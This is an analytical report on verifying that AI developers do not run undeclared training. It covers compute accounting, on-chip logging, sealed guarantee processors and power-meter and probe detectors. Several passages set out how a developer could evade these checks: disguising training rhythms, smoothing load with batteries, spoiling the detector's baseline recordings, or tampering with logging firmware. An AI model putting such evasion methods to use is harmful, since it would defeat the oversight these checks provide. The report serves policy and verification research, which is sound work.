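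Utilization is also hard to predict from one job to the next. Pedersen and colleagues compared 608 training jobs by a single research group, all using the same type of chip and training software. Jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35% utilization, and jobs on 1,536 chips averaged 12%. In another case, engineers had left a debugging setting on in the code for a robotics model, which made the chips wait for unnecessary checks. Utilization rose 2.5 times when they removed it. A verifier who assumed the faster speed would have been unable to account for 60% of that job's chip-hours, and the developer could have explained the gap only by finding its own mistake.

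Many developers may not know their own figures. When Pedersen and colleagues began their review, 80% of the chip-hours had no measurement of MFU, and some of the existing measurements were wrong. For one job on 288 chips, the reported MFU was 54%, but the chips' own counters indicated 26%. The training software had not adjusted for a feature of the model that made its calculations smaller, so it overstated the number of operations about threefold. If the company had declared that number of operations in good faith, the job would have appeared to account for almost three times as many chip-hours as it used.

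A verifier has less evidence about what utilization to expect from reinforcement learning. The model spends much of each run generating attempts at its tasks, and the chips have to read its weights from memory for each token, so their arithmetic units are often idle. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, assume a utilization of 15–35% for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, their article gives 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another. If a verifier accepted a figure of 5% and the developer actually reached 20%, the developer could use three quarters of the declared chip-hours for undisclosed work.

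### How developers divide their computing

Long, steady training runs are the easiest work to account for, because the developer tunes them carefully and logs every step. They are also a small part of the chips' work. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of models it released. Using documents from stock-market listings, they estimate the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went into experiments, generating synthetic data and training models the companies never released. An outsider can't tell how much of it was for those unreleased models, which are the ones a verifier most wants to find.

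These are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu caution that research probably has lower utilization than final runs, so its share of operations may be smaller than its share of spending. Some inputs are also rough. About 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs comes from a single video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

Inference takes much of the remaining computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference and about half for research and development, which includes training. Figures Epoch AI took from press reports suggest that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion (about 60%) on training and research that year and $2.7 billion (about 40%) on inference.

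Suppose the data centre in the example has a similar mix, with 50% of chip-hours going to inference, 5% to final training runs, and 45% to experiments and other research. Suppose also that the verifier underestimates utilization by five percentage points for each kind of work.

| Work | Chip-hours credited | Utilization assumed | Utilization reached | Chip-hours left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 10.8 million | 35% | 40% | 1.4 million |
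| Experiments and other research | 97.2 million | 10% | 15% | 32.4 million |
| Inference | 108 million | 15% | 20% | 27 million |
| Total | 216 million | | | 60.8 million |

The same error frees a much larger share of the time spent on experiments than on final runs, because five percentage points is a third of 15% but only an eighth of 40%. The developer can also use the leftover hours more efficiently than the work that hid them. At 40% utilization, 60.8 million chip-hours are enough for a secret run of 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Accounting perfectly for every final training run would reduce the leftover hours by only about 2%.

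### Idle chips, failed jobs and experiments

Idle chips are a minor problem, because they draw much less power than busy ones and the verifier can leave their hours out of the total. A harder problem is chips that are assigned to a job but doing little, such as those waiting for a slower chip to finish its part of a step.

Failed jobs use computing but leave little output. Suppose a training run occupies all 100,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every six hours. A crash halfway between two checkpoints loses three hours of work, or 300,000 chip-hours. The developer then restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps. Its log shows the same work twice, as it would if the developer had inflated its total by claiming one job twice. Logging each step as it happens and keeping records of the failure could help, but a dishonest developer could crash a job on purpose.

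Experiments raise the same problems on a larger scale. A company might run thousands of them, each with untested, unoptimized code, so the verifier has no similar job from which to estimate utilization. Researchers also stop many of them early. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable utilization from similar jobs on similar clusters, or from a theoretical model of how the chips process a job. Both methods should work better for a standard language model than for a new design.

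### Jobs that belong to someone else

Some data centres also use AI chips for physics simulations, drug design and other work that involves no AI model. If the verifier accepted job labels without checking them, a developer could label a training run as a weather forecast. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors where possible. Otherwise, the verifier could re-run parts of a simulation between two saved states, much as it would for a training run, or examine the code or the movement of data to confirm that the job isn't AI. For work that isn't secret, the operator could show the verifier what it ran.

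The company using a data centre may also not be the one that owns it. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Constantin (2026), SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX would have to declare the chips, but only Anthropic could explain what it used them for.

This can help a verifier, because a cloud company keeps its own record of the chip-hours it sells. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's computing as

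FLOP = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips,

add up all of the customer's jobs and compare the total with the hours on its bills. A developer could not leave a rented cluster out of its declaration unless the cloud company also kept quiet. But where nobody has measured the operations, the proposal allows the cloud company to assume a default utilization. The resulting figure contains no more information than the bill. Two customers who rented the same chips for the same time would get the same FLOP, even if one had trained twice as efficiently as the other.

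Customer confidentiality creates a further gap, because the prompts that a verifier needs to re-run inference may contain medical records or state secrets. Some companies offer contracts under which they keep no prompts. If a tenth of the inference in the example fell under such contracts, the verifier would have only the developer's word for how 10.8 million chip-hours were used.

Baker and colleagues propose several ways to reduce this gap:

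- Large customers could store their own prompts and produce them when asked.
- The developer could store prompts, encrypted, for only a few days.
- The developer could give the verifier a hash of each exchange as it happens. The verifier would choose some of the hashes at random, and the developer would keep only those exchanges.
- Customers with little data could simply confirm that their use was genuine.

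The last proposal relies on so many customers that a developer could hardly get them all to lie. But customers might not notice if the developer answered them with a somewhat smaller model than it declared, which would free some of the chip-hours. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference.

### The leftover grows with the fleet

In the worked example, each percentage point of error in utilization could hide 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP of secret training, if the secret run is as efficient as the declared work. This amount grows in proportion to the number of chips and the length of time, but a legal threshold is fixed, so a large developer could more easily hide a run of a given size.

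Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) expresses each developer's chips as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, which have about the same peak speed as the chips in the example. The table shows the same calculation for the five fleets that Epoch AI has estimated.

| Developer | Chips at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (90% range) | FLOP left over in 90 days for each percentage point of error |
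|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | 4.8 × 10^25 |

For OpenAI, an error of one percentage point in the fleet's average utilization leaves room for a run above California's threshold. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, a verifier would have to know that average to within about 0.07 points. These fleets have also been growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about 17-fold in two years, so an account would have needed to be about 17 times as accurate at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023 to rule out a run of the same size.

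The verifier needs to count the chips on site because the ranges in the table are so wide. Outside estimates of OpenAI's fleet differ by more than 900,000 chips, nine times as many as the example data centre holds.

Accounting for chip-hours separately by data centre or by week doesn't reduce the total left unexplained, but it limits how a developer can use the unexplained hours. If the developer has to match each week's chip-hours to that week's work, it can't use them all at once by running every chip on a secret model for 18 days. It has to train slowly on a small share of the chips, or spread the run over several sites and coordinate them.

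### What would narrow the error?

The most direct improvement would be to measure utilization instead of assuming it. Nvidia's chips already have counters that record how often their matrix units are busy. Pedersen and colleagues estimate utilization as

(busy cycles ÷ all cycles) × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed).

A chip that ran at 80% of its maximum clock speed, with its matrix units busy for half of all cycles, would score 40%. In controlled tests, the corrected estimate was within two percentage points of the true figure for at least 95% of calculations. On a real training run with 6,144 chips, it was within one point of the developer's figure on average.

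The correction is necessary because chips process tables of numbers in fixed-size blocks and fill incomplete blocks with zeros, so the hardware does a few percent more operations than the model needs. The counters also include the repeated operations that HFU includes and MFU leaves out. In the worked example, a two-point error would still leave 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP unaccounted for, a fifth of what a ten-point error would leave. Pedersen and colleagues designed the method for companies that want to find waste on their own chips, and the company's own software collects the readings. A verifier who suspected the company would need some other assurance that the readings were genuine.

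Combining two of the options can also help. If a developer exceeded the utilization assumed in option A, the change might show up as an unexpected power pattern under option C. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could reduce false alarms by helping an honest but inefficient developer reach the assumed utilization, and perhaps paying it for the trouble. Between rival states, this would mean sharing technology, but Baker and colleagues argue that the possible gains in utilization are limited because training already commonly reaches half the theoretical maximum.

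The remaining proposals need more equipment. Cankaya and colleagues would match declared work against records from network taps. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. Together, these processors could certify that nobody had used more than a certain number of FLOP to train a model on a given set of chips, without revealing the exact numbers. That would remove the need to estimate utilization, but nobody has yet built such a device to the standard rival states would require.

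Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. A group of, say, 128 chips could have fast internal links and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that goes in and out during inference, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. Leftover hours on those chips would be of little use for training a large model from scratch. Smaller runs could still fit inside a group. In 90 days, 128 chips provide about 276,000 chip-hours, almost twice what R1's reinforcement learning reportedly took.

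### Is compute accounting workable?

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, and they expect that sensors combined with re-running could eventually verify compliance independently of other methods. But they say developers could probably get around the technical methods until there has been substantial progress. They list estimating the best achievable utilization for a given job and cluster as an unsolved problem.

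Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful. They write that, for most ways of classifying what chips are doing, showing that too few hours remain is "a non-trivial argument". Overall, they consider it difficult to verify that known chips aren't being used for a large training run. Re-running declared work requires a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also expect better algorithms to shrink the runs that a verifier has to find. Still, they think physical inspections and other kinds of access could often substitute for missing technology if governments wanted an agreement badly enough.

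The disagreement is partly about the size of the run. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to large-scale computing. A run on 10,000 chips for 90 days would take up 10% of the data centre in the example. If the developer reached 40% utilization, the verifier would have to assume at least 36% to be sure of leaving less than 10% unexplained. This precision may be achievable for a well-understood training run, but Nvidia's figures suggest that it is far from achievable for experiments and reinforcement learning.

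## Can AI chips keep a record from which the developer cannot omit entries?

Compute accounting is imprecise because the verifier has to estimate how much computation each chip did. The estimate would matter much less if the chips recorded which models they worked on. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes such a record and a way to check it by inspecting a small number of chips.

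### Fingerprints of the weights

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights across many chips, and during training each chip holds an up-to-date piece of the model. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) interrupts the chip at random moments, on average once every ten days. The firmware then copies the chip's weights to the developer's storage and computes a hash of them. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load innocuous weights just before each interruption.

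The verifier later picks chips at random and examines them in the data centre or at a neutral site. An inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads its hashes and looks for signs of tampering. For each hash, the developer has to produce the weights it came from and a training transcript similar to a proof-of-learning log. The two sides then re-run parts of the recorded training on a cluster they both trust.

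In Shavit's scheme, inspectors start from the chips rather than the developer's records. A secret training run leaves hashes that match no declared run. Shavit suggests that snapshots could cover inference too, since a chip running inference also holds the model's weights. The scheme might then expose a model that the developer trained elsewhere, once staff began using it on monitored chips.

### How many chips to inspect

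Suppose a run takes *H* FLOP and lasts *T* days, and each chip performs *a* FLOP per day. The run uses *H*/(*aT*) chips. If the developer owns *C* chips, a randomly chosen chip took part in the run with probability *H*/(*aTC*).

The chip must also have saved a snapshot. If it saves *f* a day on average, the chance that it saved at least one during an inspection period of *T*ₘ days is 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ). One inspection therefore exposes the run with probability

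*q* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)).

To catch the run with probability *p*, the verifier has to inspect

*n* = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*)

chips, spread over the *T* days of the run.

In the example data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of ten percentage points in utilization could hide a run that occupies 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. With a snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, 95% of those chips have a snapshot, so *q* is 0.19. The verifier needs to inspect only 11 chips to have a 90% chance of catching the run. The chips' utilization doesn't matter, because the inspector checks which weights each chip held.

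| Undeclared run | Chips occupied for 90 days | Chips to inspect for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 43.2 million chip-hours | 20,000 | 11 |
| 21.6 million chip-hours | 10,000 | 24 |
| 2.8 million chip-hours (as reported for DeepSeek-V3) | 1,300 | about 190 |
| 147,000 chip-hours (as reported for turning V3's base model into R1) | 68 | about 3,600 |

The number of inspections needed is roughly proportional to the number of chips the developer owns and inversely proportional to the size of the run. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 17 times as large as the example, so finding a run the size of R1's in that fleet would take around 250,000 inspections a year. Shavit expects that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 250 inspectors would be enough. Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, among ten million chips,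 would take 232 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

A developer can do little to avoid detection by changing how many chips it uses and for how long. Using fewer chips for longer gives the inspectors more time to find one of those chips, and Shavit calculates that stretching a run up to a hundredfold lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. If the developer in the example trained its secret model on all 100,000 chips for 18 days, two inspections would be enough.

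Very small runs can escape detection. The fine-tuning run by Muennighoff and colleagues took 26 minutes on 16 chips. If each chip saves one snapshot every ten days, there is a 97% chance that none of them would have saved a snapshot during the run, so even a verifier who inspected every chip would probably find no record of it.

The check on transcripts is the least developed part of the scheme. A developer caught with an unexplained hash would try to invent an innocent history for the weights it came from. Shavit considers this harder to prevent than the forgeries that proof-of-learning guards against, because the developer knows the true history and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than the original run took. To prevent this, the firmware could log a hash of the data and settings when a run starts, before anyone can know which weights a snapshot will capture. But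 in reinforcement learning the model generates its training data during the run, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance.

### Authentic and comprehensive records

The scheme also relies on every chip running the logging firmware. Secure boot is meant to ensure this by letting a chip start only with system software that an approved party has signed. That party is usually the chip's manufacturer, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer the authority to sign to a verifier.

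The approved software can then use a private key in the chip to sign workload certificates. A certificate might record that a set of weights came from particular code and data, or that a particular model produced a piece of text. Confidential computing, the technology behind the secure enclaves used in audits, would let a verifier test the model and data named in a certificate without seeing them.

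A valid signature shows that a certificate is authentic. Baker and colleagues distinguish authenticity from comprehensiveness, which means the developer hasn't deleted any certificates or avoided making them.

Deletion is the easier problem. The chip could store a count of its certificates that only the approved software can change, and only by increasing it. If the count is 412 and the developer hands over 411 certificates, one is missing. As in attestation, the verifier would send a fresh random number to prevent the developer from reusing an old reply. Certificates could also state how many chip-hours each job took, which would help with compute accounting.

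A count of certificates doesn't help if the developer turned the approved software off, ran a job and turned it on again. Many chips allow their owners to disable secure boot. A firmware update could remove that option, but Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers' earlier attempts had exploitable flaws. The researchers also suggest a second counter in the hardware, which would advance on every clock cycle that the chip ran without approved software. From a reading above zero, an inspector could tell that the chip had run without approved software, but not what it had done.

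The developer might also connect monitored chips to others that keep no records. To prevent this, each monitored chip could exchange data only with chips that have proved they run the approved software.

Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat all of these measures. Shavit accepts this and relies on tamper evidence instead. Most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, and a developer hiding a large run has to attack many chips. In the example, the developer would have 20,000 damaged chips, and 11 random inspections would again have about a 90% chance of finding at least one, if inspectors always recognize the damage.

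### A second processor in a sealed case

Petrie and colleagues' design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), seals each AI chip in a case with a "guarantee processor." This processor sits between the chip and the rest of the data centre, so it can read all the instructions and data that go in or out. It also encrypts and signs what leaves the case. Guarantee processors in different cases can authenticate each other and combine their records into one statement about a whole cluster.

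A statement that no model's training exceeded a computing limit covers everything the cluster's devices did, which no certificate for a single model can do. But the statement does not cover chips outside the cluster.

If someone tries to open the case, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the private key, so the device can no longer sign anything. The mechanism can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

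An early description, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), suggested that all executable instructions might have to pass through the second processor before the AI chip could load them. Petrie and colleagues have since broadened the definition and list feasibility problems with the original version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the technical part of their work, also considers adapting the network controllers that connect servers. It lists the tamper-evident case and a trustworthy guarantee processor as future projects.

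In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Ansari puts FlexHEG and tamper-resistant on-chip metering in the category "requires R&D," which means that they are technically plausible but had no working prototype in the literature reviewed in April 2026. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If the work had begun that April, metering would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they warn that early versions may have to compromise on security.

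### What today's chips can record

Existing AI chips have some of the parts needed for such a record. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has a private key fused in at manufacture, secure boot, attestation, and counters for operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. But the counters were designed for debugging, and their readings are accessible through firmware that does little to stop an owner from changing them. Large training runs use thousands of chips, and Ansari says that enclaves on AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that it would add this.

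Nvidia also supplies software that collects such readings across a data centre. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mention three programs, DCGM, UFM and NCCL, that can show an operator how a cluster is set up. Such software may be the easiest way for a cooperative developer to document its work. However, the operator runs the software and receives the readings, so it could leave out some machines' readings before passing on the rest. O'Gara and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could make such software secure enough to enforce rules. Data centres also use equipment from several suppliers, each with its own tools.

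Location checks are closer to use. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that such checks have worked in demonstrations on H100s. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up a network of several dozen servers and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. The checks help a verifier confirm where a chip is, but a chip in its declared location could still be training an undeclared model.

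US legislation has the same limit. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in May 2025 (Nellis, Reuters), is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism could be a location check or periodic visits to count the chips. The requirement would not cover an American developer's chips at home, and it does not address what the chips compute.

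*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (July 2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act and two other chip bills. Negotiations were still going on in mid-November. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

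Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Shavit's calculation would fail for the same reason if the developer knew which chips the inspectors would choose.

### Could a developer falsify the record?

The security record of such hardware is mixed. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and that secure boot has failed at Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. These large companies had strong commercial reasons to avoid such flaws, and a state helping its developers hide a model would have far more resources than a student.

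Security shows some signs of improving. People used to remove the restrictions on iPhones routinely, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with old software. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, who originated the FlexHEG idea, points to a US military research project that produced software free of exploitable bugs between 2013 and 2017. Engineers did this by proving mathematically that the software met its specification. Baker and colleagues expect AI to make such proofs cheaper. But a proof about software doesn't protect the chip it runs on, and AI chips are much more complicated than dedicated security chips. Baker and colleagues found that manufacturers seldom pay leading outside experts to attack their hardware.

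A rival state may also not trust the company that designed or made the chips. Shavit mentions that a chipmaker and a developer could together create firmware with a hidden way to switch off the logging. Publishing the design of the security parts would help, but the verifier would also have to confirm that the real chip matches the design and that the published part isn't a decoy. Engineers can check this by stripping a chip layer by layer and scanning each layer with an electron microscope. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys the chip, so it would only be practical for a small sample.

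Even trustworthy firmware may be unable to identify which numbers in a chip's memory are weights, because nothing marks them. Different programs store weights in different places, and a developer could disguise them or hide a finished model in an ordinary-looking output file. Shavit suggests that the chip log a copy of its program along with the memory, so that the verifier can work out later where the weights were. Baker and colleagues list the general problem of identifying deliberately disguised models and data as unsolved. Requiring the developer to explain every hash helps somewhat, because unexplained weights are just as suspicious when scrambled. To hide a model, a developer would do better to steer the logging towards the wrong part of the memory than to scramble the weights.

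A developer could more easily omit a training run by claiming that the chip was doing work that involves no AI model, such as simulating the climate, because there would then be no weights to log. Shavit knew of no simple way to tell such work from AI training, and would exempt some chips from logging until there is one. The guarantee would then cover only the monitored chips, and an exempt chip would be an obvious place to hide a run. Software can help classify jobs by their power use and data traffic. Ansari cites a system that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested it against developers trying to deceive it. O'Gara and colleagues expect such developers to add irrelevant calculations or split a job between data centres.

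### Surveillance, remote control and cost

Critics worry that monitoring built into chips could be put to other uses. O'Gara and colleagues, who support research on such monitoring, acknowledge that governments could use it to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities, and that companies fear for their trade secrets. They would therefore restrict it to chips for large-scale AI, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. In Shavit's scheme, the verifier sees only hashes, and the weights stay with the developer or go to a sealed cluster. Petrie and colleagues would make the whole FlexHEG design open source so that owners could check what it does. These measures address the fear of hidden spying well, but a government could still openly demand more information once every chip could provide it.

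The risk of remote control is a more serious objection. Nvidia says that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defense of the bill, responds that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. This defense doesn't fully apply to FlexHEG. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless its guarantee processor received a firmware update about every three months. Whoever signed the updates could then disable the chips by withholding updates. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that gives any one party this power.

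Petrie and colleagues would let a group of states control the updates jointly. They would also separate the tamper-response mechanism from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But verifying a developer's list doesn't require the power to stop its chips, because counters and inspections can reveal a missing record. A scheme limited to counters and inspections would be easier for a rival state to accept.

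Logging can also slow a large training run, because the chips wait for one another and a snapshot on one can delay them all. If 100,000 chips each saved a snapshot every ten days, there would be 10,000 interruptions a day. If each interruption lasted one second, the run would lose about 11% of its time. Saving a snapshot on each chip every 100 days would reduce the loss to about 1%, but the verifier would have to inspect roughly four times as many chips.

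Replacing old chips would cost much more. Baker and colleagues calculate a cost of $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each. New firmware can fix some flaws, but others are permanently built into the hardware. A developer could also keep its old chips for the work it wanted to hide, so a verifier could not ignore them. Baker and colleagues consider the security problems of on-chip monitoring especially severe, because the same chip has to do the AI work and keep the record. They suggest attaching separate devices to the chips instead, because engineers could design these for security rather than speed and add some of them to existing data centres.

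## Can power meters and network taps reveal an undeclared training run?

A verifier that doesn't trust a developer's chips can add its own power meters and network taps to existing data centres. These work from outside the chips, so the developer can't change their readings with software. In early tests, power meters have been very good at detecting training on chips that were supposed to be doing something else. But those tests used either a simulated data centre or a single chip, and real developers' data centres also do a lot of declared training.

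### Why training leaves a trace

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of data, then combine their results before any of them can start the next step. The chips use nearly full power while they calculate and about 30% less while they exchange results. Because they all have to wait for the slowest chip, they switch between the two together, and the whole building's power use rises and falls about once a second. These swings are large enough that grid operators already look for ways to smooth them.

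Inference has no such shared rhythm. Servers add and drop users' requests at every step, and separate servers work independently, so their fluctuations partly cancel out.

Traffic between chips is a second trace of training. The chips exchange gradients, which specify how to change the model's weights, with one gradient for each weight. Scher and Thiergart calculate that when Meta trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 405 billion weights, each group of 128 chips had to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. For inference, the same group would need to receive only about 85 kilobytes of text a second, or 1.5 million times less.

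### One meter for a whole data centre

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a single meter at the building's power input could detect the rhythm of training. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. A main job took 90% of the computing load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was either training or inference, and the detector had to classify it from five minutes of readings.

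The obvious method is to look for a peak at one frequency. It found 98% of simulated runs with a steady rhythm, but real runs drift, because an overheated chip or a congested cable can slow every step for seconds or hours. With a drift of 0.4 cycles per second, the method found only 23%. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

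1. Divide the readings into overlapping 16-second frames.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the typical strength in that frame.
3. Find the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest score.

If *k*ⱼ is the number of the frequency chosen in frame *j*, *L*ⱼ(*k*ⱼ) is the logarithm of its relative strength, and *N* is the number of frames, the score is

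(1/*N*) × [sum of *L*ⱼ(*k*ⱼ) − sum of |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|].

The second sum penalizes jumps between frequencies. A training run scores well even if its frequency drifts, because a path that changes frequency gradually can follow it. Inference scores badly because no such path has a strong signal for long.

At a 1% false alarm rate, the tracker found every run at drifts up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% at the largest drift tested. It needs only a modest meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. If each reading averages over a full second, detection falls to 32%, because the reading then covers about one complete rise and fall in power and the rhythm averages out.

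### What it costs to hide from the meter

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways a developer might disguise a run, mostly by disturbing or blurring its rhythm. The tracker still found at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 settings tested. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated it, and the most effective version of this hid training in 73% of five-minute windows.

A real training run lasts much longer than five minutes. A day has 288 five-minute windows, and an honest site would set off an alarm in about three of them by chance. A run that sets off an alarm in 7% of them, or about 20, therefore stands out. A test that combines the windows, with about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per run, caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. For nearly all the others, the evidence did not build up over time, so the same test would probably never catch them.

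This disguise doesn't slow the chips down, but it makes the model learn less from the same amount of computing. In an experiment with a language model of 30 million weights, the most effective version needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, or 81% more after careful tuning. If the 93% figure held for large models, the 43.2 million chip-hours that a developer could hide from compute accounting in the example data centre would achieve only as much as about 22 million chip-hours of ordinary training. However, the figure could be quite different for a model with a trillion weights, which is more than 30,000 times as large as the one tested.

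Batteries between the chips and the meter are another weak point, because they could smooth out the load without making training less efficient. A data centre might also install them innocently, to avoid disturbing the grid. The verifier would then have to meter the batteries, which charge and discharge in the same rhythm as the chips' load, or move its meter closer to the chips.

An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone was training a model. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads with a similar rhythm, including inference requests that arrive at regular intervals and a repeating calculation unrelated to AI. Their detectors classified each of these as training at least 97% of the time. An honest developer that ran a large batch of evaluations overnight might therefore have to explain an alarm to inspectors.

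### A probe on a single chip

A probe next to the chip gives a much more detailed signal than a meter for the whole building. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five seconds of readings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training was especially easy to recognize when the chip updated the weights, because this step mostly moves data in and out of memory and causes a brief dip in power.

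Chips also report their own power use, and an earlier study identified training from such reports with 98% accuracy. But the developer's software reads those figures, so it could replay old ones while the chip did something else. A verifier's own probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising a training run, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The hardest disguise to detect was caught only 48% to 88% of the time by a detector trained on the other three. Adding a rule that checked for a dip in the measurements raised this to at least 98%.

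A verifier can't anticipate every way of disguising a training run, so Scher and Thiergart suggested recording the signals of permitted work and treating any other signals as suspicious. A hidden run would then have to resemble a particular declared job, which is harder than not looking like training.

Kimpson tested this idea in November 2026 with 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200 GPU. The declared activity was reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of this activity and used separate recordings to set how unusual a signal had to be for the detector to flag it. Every second, the detector checked a five-second window of current, and it raised an alarm when it flagged three of the last five checks.

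On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes among the inference. The detector found all 188 that the recordings captured in full. The alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and for the rest it came on after a median of 3.0 seconds. There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at once, which a large training run should cause. Kimpson did not test groups of chips.

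### Who decides what counts as normal?

Kimpson's detector needs accurate recordings of declared work to perform well, but these come from chips that the developer controls. The study tested the detector with recordings that were deliberately spoiled in several ways.

| Recordings of declared work | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Detector finds all 188 episodes | One in 8.8 hours |
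| Only reply generation | Detector still flags it | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Only reply generation, but idle time also used to set the threshold | Detector misses all 188 episodes | None |
| Training mixed in | Detector can miss it | None |

The second case is a nuisance, but the verifier can at least see that something is wrong. The third case involves no sabotage: the model was fitted only to reply generation, so it scored idle time as unusual. Including idle time when setting the threshold raised the threshold until hidden training fell below it. In the fourth case, the developer sabotages the detector by training a model while the verifier is recording. The detector may classify training as normal from then on, even if training makes up only a fairly small share of the recordings.

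In the last two cases, the monitor raises no alarm, just as it would at an honest site. The recording is in effect another declaration by the developer, that these signals come only from permitted work. A verifier that uses it unchecked to look for undeclared training is relying on the developer's word. Inspectors who compare nuclear warheads with a reference warhead have a similar problem, because they first have to establish that the reference is genuine.

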